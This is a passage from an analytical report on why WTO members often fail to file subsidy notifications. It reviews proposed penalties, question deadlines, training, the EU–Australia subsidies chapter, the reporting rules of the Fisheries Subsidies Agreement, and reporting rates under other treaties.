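| Over three years | Nothing further specified | The label "Inactive Member"; almost no training |

The surcharge would have been modest, adding 5,000 Swiss francs for a country that paid 100,000 a year in dues. The other measures would have reduced a government's influence and standing. They were harsher in some respects than the rules for debtors, since a member would have become "inactive" a year sooner.

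Under the draft, a member could avoid the penalties by asking the Secretariat for help and cooperating with it. A developing country could avoid them by explaining what help it needed. If the member approved, the Secretariat could file a notification on the member's behalf. The penalties were therefore aimed mainly at governments that neither reported nor asked for help.

If the rules had been in force in October 2026, the 93 members without a 2025 subsidy report would have faced the first set of penalties unless they had used this way of avoiding them. ABS News Service reported in April 2026 that 78 members had not filed their 2023 reports, which were by then almost three years late. Those 78, nearly half the membership, could have been classed as "inactive" for missing subsidy reports alone. Some of these governments might have reported to avoid the penalties. But the WTO works by consensus,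 so it could adopt the penalties only if the governments most likely to face them agreed.

The African Group, Cuba and India opposed the draft. According to Baliño, they pointed to their limited capacity and said that rich countries should also meet their own transparency duties, including those on services and intellectual property. Kwa and Lunenborg support the second point with figures on services, where members must report important new laws at least once a year. Since 1995 the United States had made two such notifications and Albania 122.

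A government short of staff could have asked the Secretariat for help, which weakens the objection about capacity. Kwa and Lunenborg reply that the draft did not say who would decide whether a government had "cooperated" with the Secretariat. They also doubt that the Secretariat had enough staff to help most developing countries, and worry about giving it access to confidential information.

Their strongest objection is that the draft would have penalised any member that did not provide a "complete" notification, without saying who would judge completeness. Germany, which notified about an eighth of its subsidies by value for 2006, could have been liable. So could the United States, which in its 2018 report repeatedly answered the question about trade effects by saying that they were hard to determine. Enforcing the rule would have required someone with the power to examine a government's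 subsidies independently, and the Secretariat has no such power.

The sponsors were also more lenient about farm reports, on which the United States was usually at least two years behind. Members with commitments on farm support normally have 90 days to file, but the draft allowed about two years before encouraging a late member to explain the delay.

The sponsors gradually made concessions. Hoda traced the draft through 12 revisions up to 2023. The sponsors removed the surcharge in one of the earliest, and the twelfth contained no penalties. It also no longer encouraged members to report each other's measures, and it included a request that a working group look for simpler forms. Two disputes remained. Developing countries objected to a standard section on notifications in every Trade Policy Review, and some of them, including India and China, wanted the working group to cover services and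 intellectual property as well as goods.

Hoda calls the penalties a "false step" that may have delayed an agreement by several years. But the sponsors may have won their milder provisions only because they had harsher ones to give up. In 2023 Hoda thought the General Council might soon revive the working group, but it does not appear to have done so.

Governments may have responded to the threat of penalties even though the penalties never took effect. The proposal was under discussion in 2019, and sixteen months after the deadline, six more members had filed for that year than had filed for 2015 at the same point. This is weak evidence because the difference is small, and ministers' promise in December 2017 to report their fishing subsidies properly could explain it just as well.

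### Deadlines for answering questions

The SCM Agreement requires members to answer written questions "as quickly as possible". According to USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce, however, members answer many questions years later, only orally, or not at all. A deadline for answers could help competitors find out what a government's report left out, but it would not make a government file a report.

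In October 2011 the United States proposed that the SCM Committee set deadlines and keep every unanswered question on the agenda of its twice-yearly meetings. Accounts differ on when the proposal first included specific time limits. The American report attributes them to the original proposal but cites a revision from September 2014. Chen (2024), in a trade law newsletter from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, writes that the April 2012 text left the limits to negotiation. The specific limits were therefore probably added between 2012 and 2014.

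China, Russia, India, South Africa and Brazil objected that strict deadlines would be too burdensome. In 2019 the United States made the limits voluntary, so that members would try to answer questions within 60 days and follow-up questions within 30. Several opponents welcomed the change. A revision in October 2020 acknowledged that a government might need time to consult its provinces or states. By October 2023 only China, India and Russia still objected, which was enough to prevent consensus.

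In April 2024 the United States extended the proposal's limits to 90 and 60 days. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom became its first co-sponsors. Chen thought the chances of adoption had improved greatly. At the start of 2025, however, the United States was still promoting the proposal, and the Committee does not appear to have adopted it since.

The sponsors argued in 2024 that almost all members already followed the practices they were proposing. If they were right, the many unanswered questions in the American account must be concentrated among a few governments, and a voluntary limit would put little pressure on them. The rule about the agenda might have had more effect. Under it, a question the United States asked China in 2015 about Chinese fishing subsidies would have been on the agenda of about 20 meetings by the end of 2025. But American officials kept raising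 the subject in the Committee anyway and did not get the information they wanted.

### Help with writing the reports

Members have recommended training since the WTO's first years. In 1996 a working group on notifications called for a special programme of intensive assistance, especially for the least developed countries. The submission rate for subsidy reports has fallen since the mid-1990s, although it might have fallen further without the help that followed.

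The current project has three phases and lasts about six months, according to the WTO (2026):

1. Officials attend a three-day workshop in Geneva.
2. They go home and draft their country's subsidy notification, with written comments and video calls from the Secretariat.
3. They may meet again in person if there are enough drafts and enough money.

The Secretariat ran earlier workshops in 2023 and 2024. It scheduled the 2024 workshop for December, about six months before the 2025 reports were due (WTO, 2024). The latest workshop was planned for 10–12 November 2026, a similar time before the June 2027 deadline.

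The Secretariat invited 33 governments to the 2026 round. It chose least developed countries that had not filed for 2025 and other developing countries that had not filed for at least four cycles, leaving out any that had taken part in 2023 or 2024. Only 15 of the 33 are least developed countries. Four of the others are Gulf monarchies: Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The list also casts doubt on Hoda's praise for Caribbean reporting. It includes five Caricom members (Belize, Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), and under the invitation rules none of them had filed for at least four cycles. Hoda counted the cycles from 2015 to 2021, so at best these five reported in the first half of that period and then stopped.

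By 30 October 2026 only nine of the 33 governments had said they would take part, and the chair of the SCM Committee, Raimondas Alisauskas, told members that he was disappointed, the WTO reported. It is unclear how many attended. The project had 30 places and took up to two officials per country, so it had room for at least 15 countries, and a shortage of places did not cause the low response.

The entry requirements may have deterred some governments from taking part in the training. Each government had to nominate four officials from its capital, and the Secretariat would choose at most two. All four had to work directly on subsidy notifications or similar tasks, and the Secretariat could interview them and their supervisors. These rules should ensure that the people trained are those who will write the report. But a country with one or two officials for all its WTO business cannot nominate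 four specialists, so the rules may exclude the governments that need help most. The rules are less likely to have deterred the Gulf states.

According to the WTO's draft programme, most of the workshop's first two days cover the legal rules, with nine exercises on questions such as whether a given programme is a specific subsidy. On the last day, outside experts describe how they collect information and get a notification approved at home. The workshop should help officials who do not know what to report, but it will do less for those who know the rules and cannot get figures from the finance ministry or have no time to write the report. Kwa and Lunenborg make a similar point about workshops in general.

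Even complete success would have a limited effect on the total. If nine more members had filed for 2025, the submission rate in October 2026 would have been 49 per cent instead of 44. (Fishing subsidies have a separate source of help, the Fish Fund.)

The Secretariat also plans a webinar in early 2027 on preparing notifications with AI tools, where members can compare experiences. AI models can search long budget documents and draft answers to the questionnaire, which could save a small ministry weeks of work. They would be most useful where the figures are already public. For example, Germany's federal subsidy report listed most of the money missing from its notification. An AI tool cannot supply figures that another ministry has not shared, and an official would still have to check its assessments of specificity.

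Another way to help is to require fewer reports. Hoda suggests that the least developed countries and other very small economies report every five years, or only in the year of their Trade Policy Review. This would save work for governments whose subsidies hardly affect other countries. It would also raise the submission rate automatically because fewer reports would be due, so a higher rate would not necessarily mean that governments were sharing more information.

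For tariffs and import statistics, members have gone further and let the Secretariat fill gaps itself. Kwa and Lunenborg describe a 2009 framework under which the Secretariat collects missing data from sources that members have agreed on. The Secretariat must name the source and show the data to the government concerned, which can object. This would be harder to do for subsidies, because someone has to judge whether a grant is specific or a loan is below the market rate, whereas a tariff is a published number.

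### Closer monitoring

In November 2025 the Goods Council, which oversees the WTO's agreements on trade in goods, considered 13 reports from its committees and other subsidiary bodies on the quality and timeliness of notifications, according to the WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025). A year later it ordered the new annual report on 92 notification requirements, which will track the number of notifications, submission rates and punctuality. The WTO says the Secretariat will also change the website where it publishes notifications, and that members will discuss further improvements in 2027.

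The Secretariat has published lists of missing goods notifications since the 1990s, so members could already see who was late, but subsidy reporting still fell. The new report mainly adds data on timeliness, which the submission rate does not measure. These data might embarrass larger members that file regularly but late.

The decision is easy to accept because it requires nothing more of governments. It sets no penalty, and the indicators that the WTO describes do not measure completeness, so a member could get a perfect score with a punctual report that omits most of its subsidies. If governments came to care about the score, they might even submit less complete reports to meet the deadline.

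A rule on import and export restrictions also gives reason for caution about stronger transparency tools. Since 2012 members have been able to report each other's restrictions, and if the government concerned does not respond within two months, the Secretariat enters the information in its database. Yet Kwa and Lunenborg found that the Secretariat counted only 32 members with notifications in its April 2017 report. Members presumably report only the restrictions that bother them, so most governments have little reason to worry about being reported.

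Broader talks on reforming the WTO have not yet produced anything stronger. Members have submitted many papers since 2022 but have not narrowed their differences, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe maintain. Ministers' conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 included a day of discussions, which brought no meaningful result. In October some delegations complained of too many meetings and asked to move from procedure to substance. The SCM Committee's chair is still collecting ideas on notifications for these talks and has offered to meet late members individually to discuss their reasons, which an earlier chair also asked for in 2012.

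### Publishing instead of notifying

Some trade agreements accept subsidy information posted on a public website in place of a WTO notification. The EU and Australia included such a rule in the agreement they concluded in March 2026. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has published the chapter, *Subsidies* (2026). The text could still change slightly before signature and will bind the two sides only after both complete their domestic procedures.

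For each specific subsidy, a party must disclose the legal basis and purpose, the form, the amount or budget and, if possible, the recipient's name. It can do this through its regular WTO notifications or by publishing the information online by 31 December of the following year. For a grant made in 2027, the deadline would be the end of 2028, six months before the corresponding WTO report is due. Unlike the SCM Agreement, the chapter also covers subsidies to services.

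The WTO questionnaire and the EU–Australia chapter require different information. The questionnaire asks what kind of recipient a subsidy goes to, such as producers or exporters, but does not require the names of individual firms, which are often what a competitor most wants to know. The chapter does not require trade statistics, and it requires the duration of a subsidy only if the other party asks. It also lets each side spread the information over several websites in any format.

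If a similar rule had applied to Germany's 2006 subsidies, the federal subsidy report of autumn 2007 would have met the 31 December deadline and would probably have satisfied most of the duty for federal programmes. Germany's compliance would have risen sharply, but the public would have learned nothing new. Foreign governments would still have had to find the report, translate it and work out which programmes were specific.

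Publication also depends on a government's willingness to disclose. When China joined the WTO, it promised to publish its trade-related measures in a single official journal and to translate them. USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce say China appears to have done neither for the vast majority of the measures behind its subsidies.

The EU and Australia also agreed on a deadline for answering questions about subsidies, which the SCM Committee could not do. If one of them thinks a subsidy harms its trade or investment, it can request details, and the other must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any gaps. The American proposal of 2024 offered WTO members the same limit as a voluntary target. Two governments that trust each other can accept a binding deadline more easily than 166 that must all agree. Both sides will still owe the WTO their usual notifications, because the chapter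 does not replace their duties there.

### Why nobody knows what works

Members never adopted the penalties or the deadlines for answers, the new monitoring report has not yet appeared, and the EU–Australia agreement is not in force. Only the training has run long enough to have affected compliance, and its effect would be hard to separate from other influences.

If most of the governments that join the 2026 round file on time in June 2027 and most of those that declined do not, that would not prove the workshop made the difference. The governments that accepted were probably more interested in reporting to begin with, and some might have filed anyway. Comparing the same countries before and after the workshop is also flawed, because the project selects governments that have failed to report, often for many years, and almost any change will look like an improvement.

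The overall reporting rate is no better a guide to whether these attempts worked. After two rounds of training, more reports were missing ten months after the deadline for 2025 than at the same stage for 2023. This does not show that the training failed, because it reached few countries, and filing by others could have fallen for unrelated reasons. Earlier years are just as hard to interpret because several events overlapped. Most of the biggest providers of fishing subsidies had reported them by November 2019, but by then members were discussing the penalties, negotiating a fisheries agreement and acting on the ministers' 2017 promise.

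The Secretariat could learn more about the training's effect by choosing at random which eligible governments to invite before one deadline and which to invite after it. It could then compare all the invited governments, including those that declined, with all those still waiting, so that differences between volunteers and other governments would not bias the result. But the number of governments would be small, and if only about a quarter of those invited accepted, as in October 2026, the comparison could detect the training's effect only if it was very large for those that attended.

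## What the fisheries subsidies agreement adds, and its first year

WTO members have agreed on stricter reporting rules for fishing subsidies, but not for subsidies in general. Ministers adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies in June 2022, and it entered into force on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of members had accepted it. According to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, the agreement is the organisation's first to focus on the environment. It combines three bans with new reporting duties and a fund to help poorer countries carry them out.

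The British government has published the legal text as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023). The bans are:

- A government may not subsidise a vessel or operator engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing (Article 3.1).
- It may not subsidise fishing of an overfished stock, unless the subsidy or other measures serve to rebuild the stock (Articles 4.1 and 4.3).
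- It may not subsidise fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional fisheries body manages (Article 5.1).

Regional fisheries bodies are organisations through which governments jointly manage stocks, such as tuna, that move between countries' waters and the high seas. They can also make the official findings on which the first two bans depend. A vessel counts as engaged in IUU fishing once a regional body, the coastal state or the state whose flag it flies formally determines that it is. A stock counts as overfished once the coastal state or a regional body recognises that it is. No government has to investigate a vessel for IUU fishing.

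The agreement covers specific subsidies, as defined in the SCM Agreement, for catching wild fish at sea and for related activities there, such as refuelling fishing vessels or transferring their catch to other ships. It does not cover subsidies for fish farming or inland fishing. Until 15 September 2027, other members cannot use the first two bans to challenge developing countries' subsidies for fishing in waters up to the outer limit of their exclusive economic zones, generally 200 nautical miles from the coast. The reporting duties still apply during this period.

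### What Article 8 requires

| Paragraph | What a government must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1(a) | The kind of fishing that a subsidy supports | With its regular SCM notification |
| 8.1(b) | "To the extent possible", data on stocks, conservation measures, fleet capacity, vessels and catch | With its regular SCM notification |
| 8.2 | A list of vessels and operators it has found to be engaged in IUU fishing | Every year |
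| 8.3 | The measures it uses to carry out the agreement, including the three bans | Within one year of entry into force |
| 8.4 | A description of its fisheries regime, with the relevant laws | Within one year of entry into force |
| 8.6 | Details of the regional fisheries bodies it belongs to | On entry into force |

Article 8.1 adds to the SCM notification and replaces none of it, so governments still have to give the form, amount and purpose of each fishing subsidy. The only new item they must always include is the kind of fishing. The other five are due only "to the extent possible":

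- the status of the fish stock, the reference points used to judge it, and whether other members share the stock or a regional body manages it;
- the conservation measures in place for the stock;
- the capacity of the fleet that fishes it;
- the name and identification number of each vessel that benefits from the subsidy;
- the catch by species or group of species.

The text does not define "possible" or name anyone to decide what is possible. A government that has never registered its small boats cannot list them, but another may claim that it cannot provide recipients' names even though its payment records contain them all. The SCM Agreement requires a member to explain why it left out any item on that agreement's list, but Article 8 has no equivalent rule for the additional fishing data.

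Mazzotti (2022) discusses the qualifier under the heading "Transparency Mechanisms without Teeth?", but accepts that developing countries often fail to submit reports because they lack capacity. The qualifier also applies to rich countries. Mari, who works on trade policy at the aid organisation Bread for the World, expects the major fishing nations to report only totals, citing data protection, national practice or a lack of detailed records.

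Article 8.8 gives governments another reason to withhold data because it exempts confidential information from the article's reporting requirements. The agreement does not define "confidential", so each government will probably apply its own law. A ministry that does not want to name subsidised vessels can therefore say either that it cannot compile the list or that the list is confidential.

The least developed countries, and developing countries with no more than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine catch, need to send the additional data only every four years. The world catch is roughly 80 million tonnes a year, so the threshold is about 640,000 tonnes. These countries must still submit the SCM notification itself every two years.

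Under Article 8.2, each government reports its own IUU findings. Article 8 contains no rule on nil notifications, so if a government sends no list, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no offenders or failed to report. Landlocked Switzerland sent a list in the first year, though that list may well have been empty.

Articles 8.3 and 8.4 concern laws and procedures. Article 8.3 requires members only to describe their implementing measures and to report changes promptly, although Mari describes it as a yearly duty to report all relevant support. For the fisheries regime, members need only provide a link to an official web page.

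Members can also provide a link to meet their duty under Article 8.6, which covers regional fisheries bodies. The information must include the body's founding text, the area and species it covers, the state of its stocks, its conservation measures, its procedure for IUU findings and its current list of offenders. Members of the same body can file jointly. This is probably the easiest of the duties because much of the information comes from the regional body itself.

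Article 8.5 lets any member request more information, and the other government must answer in writing "as quickly as possible", the same wording that has allowed SCM questions to go unanswered for years. A member that believes a report is missing may go straight to the new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies, whereas the SCM rules on counter-notification require it to raise the matter with the government concerned first. Article 8.7 repeats the SCM rule that reporting a measure does not prejudge whether it is legal. The Committee must examine all the information members submit at least every two years.

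### Why the bans depend on these data

The same fishing subsidy is often lawful for one boat and prohibited for another, so anyone checking whether a payment breaks the agreement needs to connect it to a vessel, a fish stock or a place.

| Ban | What an outsider needs to know | What Article 8 provides |
|---|---|---|
| IUU fishing | Who received the money, and who has an IUU finding against them | Recipient vessels "to the extent possible"; IUU findings always |
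| Overfished stocks | Which stock the recipients fish, its status, and whether anyone is rebuilding it | All of this "to the extent possible" |
| Unmanaged high seas | Where the recipients fish, and which waters regional bodies cover | No vessel positions; regional bodies' areas always |

Governments must therefore name the offenders they have identified, but they do not always have to name the recipients of their subsidies. A coastal state may know that a trawler fished illegally in its waters and still be unable to find out whether another government subsidises it.

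The first ban applies to operators as well as vessels, so an owner caught fishing illegally with one boat should lose subsidies for the others too. But Article 8.1 covers the names of vessels and not of their owners, so even full vessel data would not show which boats have the same owner.

Mari concludes that without lists of subsidised vessels, countries harmed by illegal fishing will find it impossible to bring a WTO dispute. "Impossible" is probably too strong, because some governments publish the recipients of their subsidies at home, and American officials have found many unreported Chinese programmes through their own research. But a small coastal state is unlikely to have the staff for that.

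### A fuel subsidy as an example

Suppose a rich country refunds its 400 fishing vessels the fuel duty of 20 cents a litre. They burn 200 million litres in 2026, so the refund costs $40 million. The refund is specific because only fishing vessels can claim it. In June 2027 the country reports that it spent $40 million on fuel-duty refunds for trawlers, longliners and squid boats, and says it cannot supply further details.

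The report meets the unconditional part of Article 8.1. But suppose the government's own records would show the following:

| Recipients | Fuel (million litres) | Refund | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trawler on a regional body's IUU list all year | 1.5 | $0.3 million | Prohibited |
| 60 trawlers fishing a cod stock that the coastal state recognises as overfished, with no measures to rebuild it | 30 | $6 million | Prohibited |
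| 10 squid boats on the high seas, outside any regional body's area | 15 | $3 million | Prohibited |
| The other 329 vessels | 153.5 | $30.7 million | Allowed |

Almost a quarter of the money is paid in breach of the agreement, but other members see only the total of $40 million. If the report named the vessels, another member could match the trawler to the IUU list in minutes. It still would not learn that the trawler received $300,000, because Article 8 does not require members to report the amount paid to each vessel. Data on the cod stock would show that part of the scheme supports overfishing. Even then, other members might miss the squid boats, and would probably need ship-tracking data to find them.

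The same refund could fall outside the agreement if the government offered it to every ship. Mari points out that tax exemptions on marine fuel often cover merchant and cruise ships as well as fishing boats, so governments can treat them as non-specific. Neither the bans nor Article 8 would then apply. If fishing vessels receive most of the money, another member could argue that the scheme is specific in practice, but it would need data on the recipients to prove it.

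*India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (IANS, 2026) quotes an October 2026 statement by India's fisheries ministry that the agreement does not cover subsidies for fuel, gear, ice or building boats. The agreement does not ban fuel subsidies as a category, and members are still negotiating on subsidies that contribute to overcapacity. But the fuel refunds in the first three rows of the table would be illegal because of who the recipients are, which fish they catch or where they fish.

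### Fishing subsidies in earlier notifications

Governments have had to report specific fishing subsidies under the SCM Agreement since 1995, but their notifications list these subsidies alongside those for every other industry. IISD's *Compilation of WTO Notifications on Fisheries Subsidies* gathers the fishing entries into one document for negotiators. It uses each member's most recent notification and leaves out programmes aimed at fish farming or inland fishing. It cannot show subsidies that governments did not report.

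Before the ministerial conference of December 2017, *Options for Improving the Transparency of Fisheries Subsidies* proposed that subsidy notifications include data on the fisheries that receive support. Article 8.1 later took this approach. At the conference, ministers promised only to carry out their existing duties under Article 25.3 of the SCM Agreement, according to the decision reproduced by Third World Network.

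The promise may have had some effect, since most of the biggest providers of fishing subsidies had notified them by November 2019. According to Atieno, Canada told the SCM Committee that reporting had improved over two years but that some members still had not reported. Notifications could also be incomplete, as the long American dispute with China over its fishing subsidies suggests.

According to IISD's *World Trade Organization Fisheries Subsidies Update* (2024), independent researchers estimate that global fishing subsidies totalled $35.4 billion in 2018, and that $22.2 billion of this (63 per cent) was in forms that tend to increase fishing capacity. Sumaila (2026), one of the researchers, explains that they sort programmes into harmful, beneficial and ambiguous ones and use a separate method to fill gaps in the data. The total is therefore partly a statistical estimate.

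The OECD's *Government support for fisheries should be redirected* (2025) found that 65 per cent of the support in 41 countries and territories in 2020–22 risked encouraging overfishing and illegal fishing where management was poor. This is close to the earlier percentage but does not confirm it, because the earlier one is based on the usual effect of each type of subsidy on fishing capacity, while the OECD's depends on how well a government manages its fisheries.

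The difference between the notified amounts and the independent total of $35.4 billion does not show how much governments failed to report, because the total includes spending that they may not have to notify, such as investment in fish stocks and probably some general tax relief on fuel. The notifications in IISD's compilation also cover different years. To judge how complete the fishing entries are, researchers would need to check the programmes one at a time, as Thöne and Dobroschke did for Germany.

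### Who is bound, and who has reported

In August 2025, 108 members had accepted the agreement, three short of the number required (*Nepal Accepts WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, Marine Technology News). Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Vietnam accepted it on 15 September, so the agreement entered into force with 112 acceptances (*WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force*, China's commerce ministry, 2025). India became the 123rd member to accept it on 20 July 2026 (*India joins WTO fisheries subsidies pact, becomes 123rd member to ratify*, Outlook Business, 2026).

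By November 2026 the agreement bound about 124 of the WTO's 166 members. Its bans and reporting duties do not apply to the other 42, which include Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation. These 42 members account for almost 20 per cent of the global sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026).

Reporting started slowly. The new Committee held its first regular meeting on 1 May 2026, seven and a half months after the duty to report on regional bodies took effect. The WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting* (2026) reports that 12 members had submitted notifications by then, all about regional bodies. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said she hoped members would "set an example in this Committee for the WTO".

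The WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) reports that 28 members had sent 78 notifications by 29 October. The submission rate depends on how the EU is counted. Its acceptance counted as 27 towards the threshold, but it appears only once in the Committee's lists. If the EU is counted as one party throughout, about 97 parties could have notified, and 29 per cent of them had sent at least one notification.

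Reporting under the fisheries subsidies agreement is no better than under the SCM Agreement. Leaving out the EU and its member states, about 28 per cent of parties had notified something about fishing, while a third of members had filed their 2025 SCM subsidy reports. The SCM deadline had passed sixteen months earlier, whereas the first fishing duties had fallen due only thirteen and a half months earlier. But a single web link about a regional body counts as a fisheries notification, while an SCM report can cover hundreds of programmes.

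The reports on implementing measures and fisheries regimes were due on 15 September 2026. Counting the EU as one, 86 of the original parties owed them. Only 28 members had filed anything by late October, so at least 58 of the 86, or two-thirds, had missed the deadline. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 28 likely sent only other notices.

Members that accepted the agreement after it entered into force may have a later reporting deadline. The agreement takes effect for each of them when it deposits its acceptance, according to the news site Club of Mozambique, but Articles 8.3 and 8.4 count the one-year reporting period from the entry into force "of this Agreement". Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Fisheries Subsidies Deal Now Needs Implementation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the deadline for governments in general. That would give India, which accepted in July 2026, less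 than two months to prepare both reports. If the year runs from India's own acceptance, it has until July 2027.

The Committee reviewed 34 of the 78 notifications in October. The WTO's lists of who filed what make it possible to sort them:

| Subject | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Regional fisheries bodies | 17 | Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Costa Rica, the EU, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, Tonga, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United States |
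| IUU vessels and operators | 11 | Albania, Canada, Chile, China, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Macao, New Zealand, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom |
| Implementing measures | 3 | Albania, Costa Rica, Switzerland |
| Fisheries regime | 3 | Albania, Costa Rica, Switzerland |

None of the 34 discloses a subsidy. Most concern bodies whose rules and lists were already largely public. Only Costa Rica, which chairs the Committee, and Switzerland, which is landlocked, appear under all four headings. The EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States are missing from the second row, although the 44 notifications still awaiting review could include their lists of offenders. Those 44 may also include reports on measures and regimes that arrived around the September deadline.

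Governments are hardly to blame for the absence of subsidy data so far, because Article 8.1 makes those data part of the SCM notification. The 2025 notifications were due in June of that year, before the agreement entered into force, and the next are due on 30 June 2027. The Committee meets in the weeks of 26 April and 25 October 2027, so it can examine the first regular set of fishing data in October at the earliest. In October 2026, it was still discussing draft templates for notifications.

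The agreement might not last long enough to produce a useful series of reports. Under Article 12, it ends on 15 September 2029, four years after it entered into force, unless members adopt wider rules on fishing subsidies or the General Council decides otherwise. Only two SCM deadlines fall before then, in June 2027 and June 2029. If members report as late as they do now, most of the second set of reports would arrive after the agreement expired. Countries on the four-year schedule might need to supply the additional data only once.

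### The objection that reporting costs too much

Large developing countries such as India and Indonesia do not qualify for the four-year schedule because each catches far more than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine fish, much of it from small boats. In November 2019, China raised a more general concern in the SCM Committee, saying it hoped transparency rules would not place an excessive burden on developing and least developed countries.

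In September 2026, two months after India joined the agreement, an Indian trade law institute held a webinar on implementing it. According to IANS's *Experts deliberate on WTO fisheries subsidies pact, implementation challenges* (2026), the discussion emphasised reliable fisheries data, better monitoring and reporting systems, coordination between institutions and technical capacity. Participants also discussed continued help for developing countries. India apparently expects that preparing to meet its duties will take work.

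Indonesia has not accepted the agreement's rules. Its best-known objection is that the current talks on wider subsidy rules violate the UN's law of the sea, as Trade β Blog reports. Mari makes a separate argument, that reporting is a burden for countries like Indonesia. Indonesia has nearly 600,000 small fishing boats, many unregistered and some without engines, and their owners often land fish without recording where they caught it or how much. Mari finds it understandable that small-scale fishers fear their governments may stop helping them rather than document and report a few hundred euros per boat each year.

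This is a strong argument against requiring a complete list of vessels. But Article 8.1(b) already excuses a government that can truthfully say a list is not possible, as one with 600,000 boats and no register could. Even €300 a year for each boat would cost Indonesia €180 million a year, so other members would have good reason to want at least the total and the kind of fishing, which a government must report in any case.

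Governments with industrial fleets can use the same excuse, even though they have registers, licences and payment records for every ship. Negotiators could have required names only for vessels above a certain length. That would have exempted nearly all of Indonesia's boats and still covered the distant-water trawlers and squid boats that other countries worry about most.

### The Fish Fund and Tonga's first report

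Article 7 created a fund to help developing countries carry out the agreement. Members pay into it voluntarily, and the WTO may not use its regular budget for it. By June 2026, 18 members had given or promised 15.7 million Swiss francs, about $20 million, according to PINA (2026), a Pacific news service.

Only countries that have accepted the agreement can apply to the Fish Fund, which gives the others a small incentive to join. The fund offers up to $50,000 to assess what a country needs and up to $300,000 to carry out specific provisions, according to the WTO's *Fish Fund extends deadline of second Call for Proposals to 8 May* (2026). By the end of October 2026, it had approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million, an average of about $119,000 each, and was supporting 41 members.

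The fund has attracted far more governments than the latest SCM training project, which nine had agreed to join by then. The grants probably explain some of the difference, since they can pay for several months of work in a country's own capital. The fund's applicants had also just chosen to join a new agreement, whereas the SCM project is aimed at governments that have failed to report.

By October, at least 22 of the fund's 41 beneficiaries had not submitted a notification. Twenty-eight members had notified, but at least nine of them were rich countries that would not receive grants, such as Japan and Canada, which leaves at most 19 beneficiaries. It is too early to judge the fund by these figures, because it approved its first 26 grants only in November 2025 and the rest after May 2026.

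*Promoting sustainable fishing* (Zhao, 2025) identifies several weaknesses in the fund's design, including unpredictable income, a difficult application process, unclear priorities and gaps in how it evaluates results. Income does not seem to have been the main limit so far, since approved grants are only about a quarter of the money given or promised. Weak evaluation could become a bigger problem than income. If the fund does not track which recipients file and how complete their reports are, members will learn as little from it as they have from earlier training.

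Tonga's notification was the first that the fund helped to produce. The country accepted the agreement on the day it entered into force and received a grant to assess its needs. Officials from across the government met in Nuku'alofa from 20 to 22 May 2026 to prepare the notification, and Tonga submitted it on 3 June. It had been due since the previous September, but officials completed it within about two weeks of starting the meeting. This fits the view that coordination between offices often delays small administrations.

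PINA calls the document a "fisheries subsidy notification", but the WTO's October review lists Tonga only under regional bodies. The workshop's more valuable result may be Tonga's first inventory of its fishing subsidies, which the head of its fisheries ministry said the fund had made possible. Tonga can use the inventory for its SCM notification in June 2027. It may wait longer to add the data on stocks and vessels, because its catch is small enough for the four-year schedule.

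## How self-reporting fares in other treaties

Many treaties outside the WTO also require governments to report on themselves. Jan Karlas, the political scientist who studied WTO notifications with Parízek, examined 25 such treaties in *Why states inform* (2022). They cover arms control, the environment and human rights, and are open to all states. Karlas asked why some governments submit most of their required reports while others report only occasionally.

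### Who reports across 25 treaties

Karlas found little evidence that governments report more reliably when they support a treaty or when their policies already fit its aims. The most important factors were how well other countries in the region reported and the state's own economic and administrative capacity. An earlier study, *National Reporting in the Framework of Human Rights Treaties* (Karlas, 2019), found that a region's level of reporting was by far the strongest predictor.

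As with subsidy reports, neighbouring countries may have similar reporting records without copying one another. They may, for example, have attended the same UN workshops.

The results also seem to depend on which treaties and explanations the analysis includes. *Self-Reporting Compliance in International Institutions*, a conference paper by Karlas, examines reporting under 39 treaties, some of them on trade, between 2000 and 2015. In that analysis, a government's general interest in international cooperation did matter, as did the number of reporting states and the frequency of reports. The two findings about attitudes can both be true, since a government may favour cooperation in general but care little about a particular treaty.

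Like the WTO's submission rate, both studies concern whether governments report, not whether their reports are true.

The 44 per cent submission rate for the WTO's 2025 subsidy reports is low by the standards of other treaties. In 2026, 129 of 173 parties (75 per cent) had reported under the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, and 95 of 142 (67 per cent) under the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. The WTO's lack of outside checks is much less unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight, not even self-reporting.

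### Ozone: nearly everyone files

Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 are phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under its Kigali Amendment of 2016, they are also cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Each year they report how much of each controlled chemical they produced, imported and exported.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to report their data for 2024 by 30 September 2025. According to the Meeting of the Parties' *Decision XXXVII/8*, 170 of the 198 parties (86 per cent) met the deadline, and 194 (98 per cent) had reported a month later. According to the Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), by July 2026 only Armenia's data for 2024 were missing, and no party owed data for any earlier year.

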